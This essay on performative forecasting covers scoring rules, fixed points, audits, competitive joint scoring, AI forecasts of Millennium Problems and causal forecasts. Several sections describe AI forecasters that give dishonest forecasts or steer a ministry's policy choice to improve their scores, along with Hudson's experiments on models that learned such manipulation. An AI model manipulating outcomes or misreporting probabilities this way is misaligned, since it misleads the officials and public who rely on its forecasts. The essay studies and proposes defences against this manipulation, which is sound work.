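A performative forecast is one that changes the probability of the event it describes. The 2014 projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases may be an example. It assumed no further intervention, and a later account described it as a "call to arms" that set off the international response. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects this and other cases, some of them speculative. For instance, confident forecasts that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US election may have kept some of her supporters at home, but that is hard to prove. There is better evidence of an effect on James Comey, then director of the FBI, who later acknowledged that he had assumed Clinton would win and that this was a factor in his decision to tell Congress about a reopened investigation days before the vote.

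Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of the event once a forecaster has announced the probability *p*. If nobody reacts to forecasts, *f*(*p*) is the same for every *p*. A forecast is self-consistent if

*p* = *f*(*p*),

so that the announced probability is still right after people have reacted to it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call this a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty. It may seem that a forecaster could never find one, because each correction for the public's reaction changes the reaction again. But if *f* has no sudden jumps, at least one self-consistent forecast always exists.

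Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of a shortage of some medicine, and people hoard more of it when the announced chance is higher. Let *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Solving *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p* gives a self-consistent forecast of 0.5. The expected Brier score for any announcement is

(*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

The first term measures how wrong the announcement is, and the second how unpredictable the shortage is.

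| Announced chance | Actual chance | Error of the forecast | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score in the table. A forecaster who cares only about the Brier score should announce either 0% or 100%, because both make it easier to predict whether a shortage will happen. These two forecasts get the same score, but the chance of a shortage is 20% after a forecast of 0% and 80% after a forecast of 100%.

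There can also be several self-consistent forecasts, meaning forecasts that are still accurate after people react to them. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and whose readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The Brier score, where lower is better, doesn't favor 10% over 90%, because both have an expected score of 0.09. If the AI may also give dishonest forecasts, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This raises the chance of a run to about 95% and gives an expected score of 0.05.

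Even an honest forecast may harm the people who hear it. For example, a correct forecast that nobody will cooperate is of little use if people don't cooperate because they believed it. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2025) studies a game in which a group must cooperate to avoid a collective loss, and players decide whether to trust forecasts by how accurate earlier ones were. In this game, searching for stable, accurate forecasts was likely to lead to the lowest total welfare.

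### Warnings that look like false alarms

Announcing a forecast can also make the predicted event less likely. Suppose an outbreak has a 30% chance of reaching the capital if nobody expects it to, and a higher announced probability *p* leads to more precautions, so that the actual probability is *f*(*p*) = 0.30 − 0.25*p*. The self-consistent forecast, where *f*(*p*) = *p*, is 0.30 / 1.25 = 24%.

An epidemiologist who calculates the 30% and publishes it will seem to have exaggerated, because the precautions reduce the chance to 22.5%. Her number was right about what would have happened without a warning, but nobody will observe that. If she announces 80% instead, the chance falls to 10%. Over 100 such outbreaks, her warnings would save the capital about 20 times, but 90 of them would look like false alarms. Her expected Brier score would be 0.58, more than twice as bad as always saying 50%.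 The self-consistent forecast would score 0.18 but save the capital only about six times.

A ministry therefore shouldn't dismiss a forecaster for false alarms without asking what people did after each warning. This isn't a good argument for exaggerating, because people who have heard ninety apparent false alarms will probably stop taking precautions, which would change *f*.

In this example, too, the forecaster can improve her score by being slightly dishonest. She scores best by announcing about 28% instead of the honest 24%, because the extra precautions make the outbreak's course more predictable. So the same incentive can lead a forecaster to play down a danger in one case and overstate it in another.

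### Scoring rules that resist influence

The logarithmic score doesn't avoid the problem either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score in some situations. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

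The error is limited, though. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most the steepest slope of *f* multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points never changes the chance by more than 1 point, the error is at most 5 points.

For a 1% risk, that is still a lot. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers an event whose chance is *p* without a forecast and moves a fraction *α* of the way towards whatever the forecaster announces. He adds audits, which penalise a forecaster more the further the announcement is from *p*. If *k* is the strength of the audits, and is large enough for the formula to apply, the best announcement under the Brier score is

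*p* + *α*(2*p* − 1) / (*k* + 2 − 4*α*),

or the nearest possible probability if this is below 0 or above 1. With *p* = 1%, *α* = 0.02 and no audits, the result is just below zero. So even if the announcement moves the chance only 2% of the way towards itself, a forecaster who maximises the Brier score should report a 1% risk as no risk at all. The logarithmic score does much better here, with a best announcement of about 0.9%. The gain from lying under the Brier score is also very small, about 0.0001, so it may have little effect on how a forecaster behaves. But the public would hear that there was no danger.

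Audits with *k* = 10 would raise the best announcement to about 0.8%. Under a proper scoring rule, audits never make the best announcement exactly match the true probability, unless that probability is 50%. Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying on audits alone. That could work for a salaried employee, but he points out that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm. An auditor also needs some idea of the true probability, and a ministry that had one would need the forecaster less.

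Oesterheld and colleagues found a scoring rule for yes-or-no questions that brings the best forecast as close to self-consistent as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react. The rule is impractical because the rewards would have to vary enormously. They compare it to paying a forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. They also prove that no proper scoring rule can achieve this level of self-consistency when there are three or more possible outcomes.

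A developer can instead change how the forecaster chooses its answer. The forecaster treats the chance produced by its last forecast as fixed, announces that chance, and repeats. In the medicine example, a first forecast of 90% produces a 74% chance of a shortage. Announcing 74% produces a 64% chance, and the forecasts then approach 50%. The forecaster ends up honest because it ignores its own influence on the outcome when it chooses the answer that would score best. But when several forecasts are self-consistent, the starting point determines which one it reaches. In the bank example, an AI that starts at 55% moves towards 10%, and one that starts at 65% moves towards 90%.

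### Making two forecasters compete

A ministry can also ask what would happen under each policy it might choose. Each forecast then assumes a particular policy, so announcing the forecast can't change the outcome by changing the policy. But the forecaster can still influence which policy the ministry chooses.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. In the ministry's terms, policy A has a 50% chance of containing an outbreak and policy B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the ministry chooses A, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster instead says A has only a 20% chance, the ministry chooses B. B usually fails, which makes its result easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score improves to −0.56.

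Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and give each its own score minus the other's. Choosing B would raise both forecasters' own scores equally, so neither would gain from it. For each policy, the ministry also uses the more hopeful of the two forecasts. If one forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance and the other honestly gives it 50%, the ministry still chooses A, and the dishonest forecaster ends up 0.22 points behind. A forecaster who overstates B's chances also loses, because the ministry then tries B and the honest forecaster's prediction is more accurate.

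Hudson proves that the ministry will choose its preferred policy under these rules, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule could guarantee this. The proof assumes at least two forecasters, all of which have the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium, where none could do better by changing only its own forecasts. It guarantees honest forecasts only for the policy the ministry chooses. Real AI forecasters can only estimate the probabilities, and those with similar errors could both score zero while giving the same bad advice. A ministry may also struggle to keep trusting the more hopeful forecast when the two disagree about something dangerous.

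Without separate forecasts for each policy, competition isn't enough to stop a forecaster from manipulating the outcome. In the medicine example, suppose the public listens to only one of two forecasters, and the other says 50%. The influential one can announce 100%, which raises the chance of a shortage to 80%, and win by 0.05 on average on the Brier score. Metaculus' head-to-head score also subtracts one team's score from the other's, so it wouldn't prevent this if the public followed only one team.

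### Whether real systems do this

The evidence that a forecaster would use its influence to improve its score is mostly mathematical. Oesterheld and colleagues ran their tests in invented worlds, not on deployed systems. Hudson trained small models in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without the competitive score, the models became more accurate about the action the user chose but much less accurate about all the actions together, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. With the competitive score, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. The score also removed much of the manipulation that other models had already learned. But Hudson had built the incentive to manipulate into the training, so the experiment tests whether the score reduces manipulation and can't show how often manipulation would arise without that built-in incentive.

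A bot that learns only from questions that have already resolved gets no reward for influencing events, since its forecasts can't change them. Hudson describes ways a forecaster could still come to influence events. A model might compare possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score. Competition between companies could also favour forecasters whose announcements tend to come true, even if nobody planned it. A ministry could contribute to that selection simply by buying the AI with the best record.

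An AI's influence depends on how the ministry uses its forecast. In the medicine example, if the ministry announces the AI's forecast alone, the AI scores best by forecasting 0% or 100%. If the ministry instead announces a weighted average, with 20% of the weight on the AI's forecast and 80% on an existing forecast of 50%, the AI's influence on the event falls from 0.6 to 0.12, and its best-scoring forecast becomes the honest 50%. This is a reason to combine forecasts regardless of which forecaster is more accurate.

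### When AI changes the thing being forecast

In 2000 the financier Landon Clay set aside $7 million for solutions to seven famous mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Problems. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved one. Early that summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve another by year's end, according to Alexander.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). By December, AI-assisted work had solved several of the Millennium Prize problems.

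One solution in 26 years is a base rate of about 4% a year, close to the 5% forecast. Alexander doesn't say how the forecasters reached their number, but any such base rate measures how fast people solve these problems without AI, not how fast a company could solve them by running 10,000 agents at once. Recent news would not have helped much either. In June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that seemed to challenge AI's promise on this problem, and an AI forecaster searching the web might well have found the article.

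The same difficulty affects other risks that AI may change, including pandemics. Forecasters can learn little from a century of outbreaks about how often outbreaks will happen if AI makes viruses easier to design or detect.

Earlier forecasts were also too cautious. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2040.

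Some of these forecasts may still turn out right on a technicality. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians, so Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2%. A solution published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. His forecast will therefore get an excellent Brier score even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

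The median answer of 17 forecasters to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A government that wants to know what AI can do should check whether a forecast is about AI's abilities or about the procedures of journals and prize committees.

### Too slow, too fast and about right

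Forecasters have misjudged AI progress in both directions.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
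| SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | 88% by the end of 2025 (survey) | 81% |
| OpenAI reaching a value of $500 billion | June 2025 (*AI 2027*) | October 2025 |
| Effects on employment and GDP | None large by now (most forecasters) | None large |

The first three rows and the last come from Todd, who found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, as they had in the institute's 2022 tournament. The other two rows come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace it described. By July 2026, their estimate of the pace was about 75%.

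Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared forecasts for 32 milestones from an older survey of AI researchers with what had happened six years later, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

Results also depend on what the forecast measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. The tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time were 33 times as long in the extrapolations as in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. So forecasters can underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still expect AI to do a researcher's job too soon.

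Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people known for good forecasts of AI have a much better record on its technical abilities than on politics, economics or culture, which will increasingly determine what happens with AI. A government assessing the danger from AI needs to know about both, but a forecaster who correctly predicted AI performance on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, may have no skill at predicting whether countries will agree on safety rules.

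### How much a few misses prove

Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasts of AI progress have a special problem, because even good forecasters should sometimes be surprised. If they give many unrelated events a 5% chance each, about one in twenty should happen, and anyone who lists only those events can make the forecasters look incompetent.

That is a fair defence of a single forecast. The Millennium forecast got a Brier score of 0.90, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the same score on one in twenty of their 5% forecasts. The miss is still some evidence against the forecaster, because one who had said 50% would have given the outcome ten times as much probability. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the one who said 50% by ten to one, at least on this subject.

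The defence weakens as misses accumulate, but more slowly than it seems. If ten unrelated events each have a 5% chance of happening, the probability that three or more happen is about 1%. But forecasts about AI are closely related, because one unexpected improvement in AI systems can raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together. In the extreme case, where all ten events depend on the same improvement, the chance that all ten happen is 5%. Todd's cases may therefore amount to only a few independent misses, most of them from a period of about 18 months.

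Even so, forecasts on tests of ability miss mostly in one direction, and Todd has a plausible explanation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would continue, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. This is usually sensible, and Metaculus encourages something similar by reminding bots in its prompt that the world mostly changes slowly. But the approach fails when the faster trend continues. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected for this, so forecasters may be able to fix the error. AI forecasters have a further disadvantage because their training data end before the newest models appear.

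### Developers' forecasts about their own products

AI companies know things that outside forecasters don't, such as how well their unreleased models perform. They also have an interest in what people believe, because optimistic forecasts attract investors and a low estimate of the danger may help a company avoid regulation.

Mayland had to decide how far to trust such a source. At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Problem. Mayland gave this statement the most weight in his forecast of 40% by 2030, which was about twice the median of both the experts and the superforecasters on LEAP. Hassabis's estimate implied a solution by about the middle of 2026, and the first one came in September, from another company.

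Other developers' forecasts have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions as settled. Four were wrong, including one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence about developers in general. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months has tended to happen in six to eighteen months. A government could treat these leaders' statements as useful information but adjust them for the leaders' past accuracy.

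A developer's forecast is also partly a plan. OpenAI decided how many agents to run on Navier–Stokes, and a company that has promised a result can spend more to get it. An outside forecaster is then predicting the company's decision, much as someone forecasting interest rates predicts what a central bank will decide.

AI forecasters use models from some of the same companies whose products they may be asked to assess. A government that wants a forecast of the danger from a company's next AI product should therefore put the same question to models from several companies. If each model forecasts less danger from its own developer's products than the other models do, that would be a good reason not to use any of them alone.

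Forecasts about AI can be performative too. Alexander asked two AI forecasters, FutureSearch and Preseen, about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, which his movement is spending money and effort to bring about. They gave 1% and 2.2% respectively. He decided that the question was probably too different from those on which these systems had proved themselves, and did not give up. If he and everyone else working on the treaty had accepted the forecasts and stopped, the chance would presumably have fallen further. The forecasts would then have looked accurate, and nobody could have found out whether they were right when they were made.

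### Conditional forecasts and what they leave out

A forecaster can often avoid influencing the answer by giving a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens. In the outbreak example, the epidemiologist could say the outbreak has a 30% chance of reaching the capital without precautions and a 5% chance with the strongest ones. Both numbers stay true whatever the ministry does in response. For AI, a forecaster could give one probability of a dangerous accident if progress continues at its current pace and another if it slows.

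But a conditional forecast doesn't show what a policy would cause. Suppose 40% of outbreaks are severe, and the ministry opens a treatment centre in 90% of severe outbreaks and 10% of mild ones. The centre always helps:

| | Chance of 20,000 cases without a centre | Chance with a centre |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outbreak | 80% | 60% |
| Mild outbreak | 10% | 5% |

Someone who knows only that a centre has opened should put the chance of 20,000 cases at 52%, since the outbreak is probably severe. If no centre has opened, the chance is only 15%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but an official who used them to decide whether to open a centre would never open one.

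A causal forecast gives the risk if the ministry opened a centre regardless of how severe the outbreak was. A forecaster calculates it by averaging the risks for severe and mild outbreaks, weighted by how common each type is. This gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5% = 27% with a centre and 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38% without one, so the centre reduces the risk by 11 percentage points.

Researchers suggested roughly this to Alexander. They think an AI could combine conditional forecasts for every relevant set of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like it, though no study has measured how well it works. The method also depends on including the right circumstances. If the AI leaves out severity in the example above, its answer will be badly wrong however many others it considers.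 Alexander had earlier proposed asking the AI for the causal answer directly, but the experts were not enthusiastic.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test, the AI systems that did badly on conditional questions seemed not to fully understand them. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement as models get more capable. Until the institute's new test shows how much they have improved, an AI's good record on ordinary questions isn't enough reason to trust it to choose between policies, which is what ministries most often need help with.

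A ministry could run a small test. If two districts have equally good claims to the next treatment centre, it could record the AI's forecasts for each choice and then toss a coin to decide. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on how bad the outbreak is, the test wouldn't confuse the severity of an outbreak with the effect of a treatment centre. The AI also couldn't steer the decision. Hudson cites work by Chen and colleagues showing that a decision-maker can get accurate conditional forecasts by choosing at random, with every option having some chance of being chosen. But no ministry could responsibly leave an outbreak untreated because of a coin toss, so this works only where every option is acceptable.

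### Testing causal forecasts in Freeciv

The institute plans to test conditional and causal forecasts in Freeciv, the strategy game from its simulated benchmark. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, such as whether a civilization goes to war, and run both versions many times. If the civilization's capital falls in 30% of games with the war and 10% of games without it, the war raised the chance of losing the capital by 20 percentage points. The researchers can then compare an AI's causal forecast with that figure.

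They can also leave the original game unchanged, run it many times, and look only at the runs in which the civilization went to war on its own. That gives the right answer to the conditional question. It may be very different from the answer to the other question, because a civilization could be more likely to start a war when it is already strong. An AI that gave the same answer to both questions would have failed to distinguish the effects of the war from the circumstances that led to it.

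Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but argues that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. Freeciv's rules stay the same throughout, whereas AI may change how fast laboratories develop vaccines or how armies fight. The game's computer players also don't normally read forecasts about themselves, though researchers could show them the forecasts and let them react. They could then measure *f*(*p*) directly by announcing different probabilities in copies of the same game.
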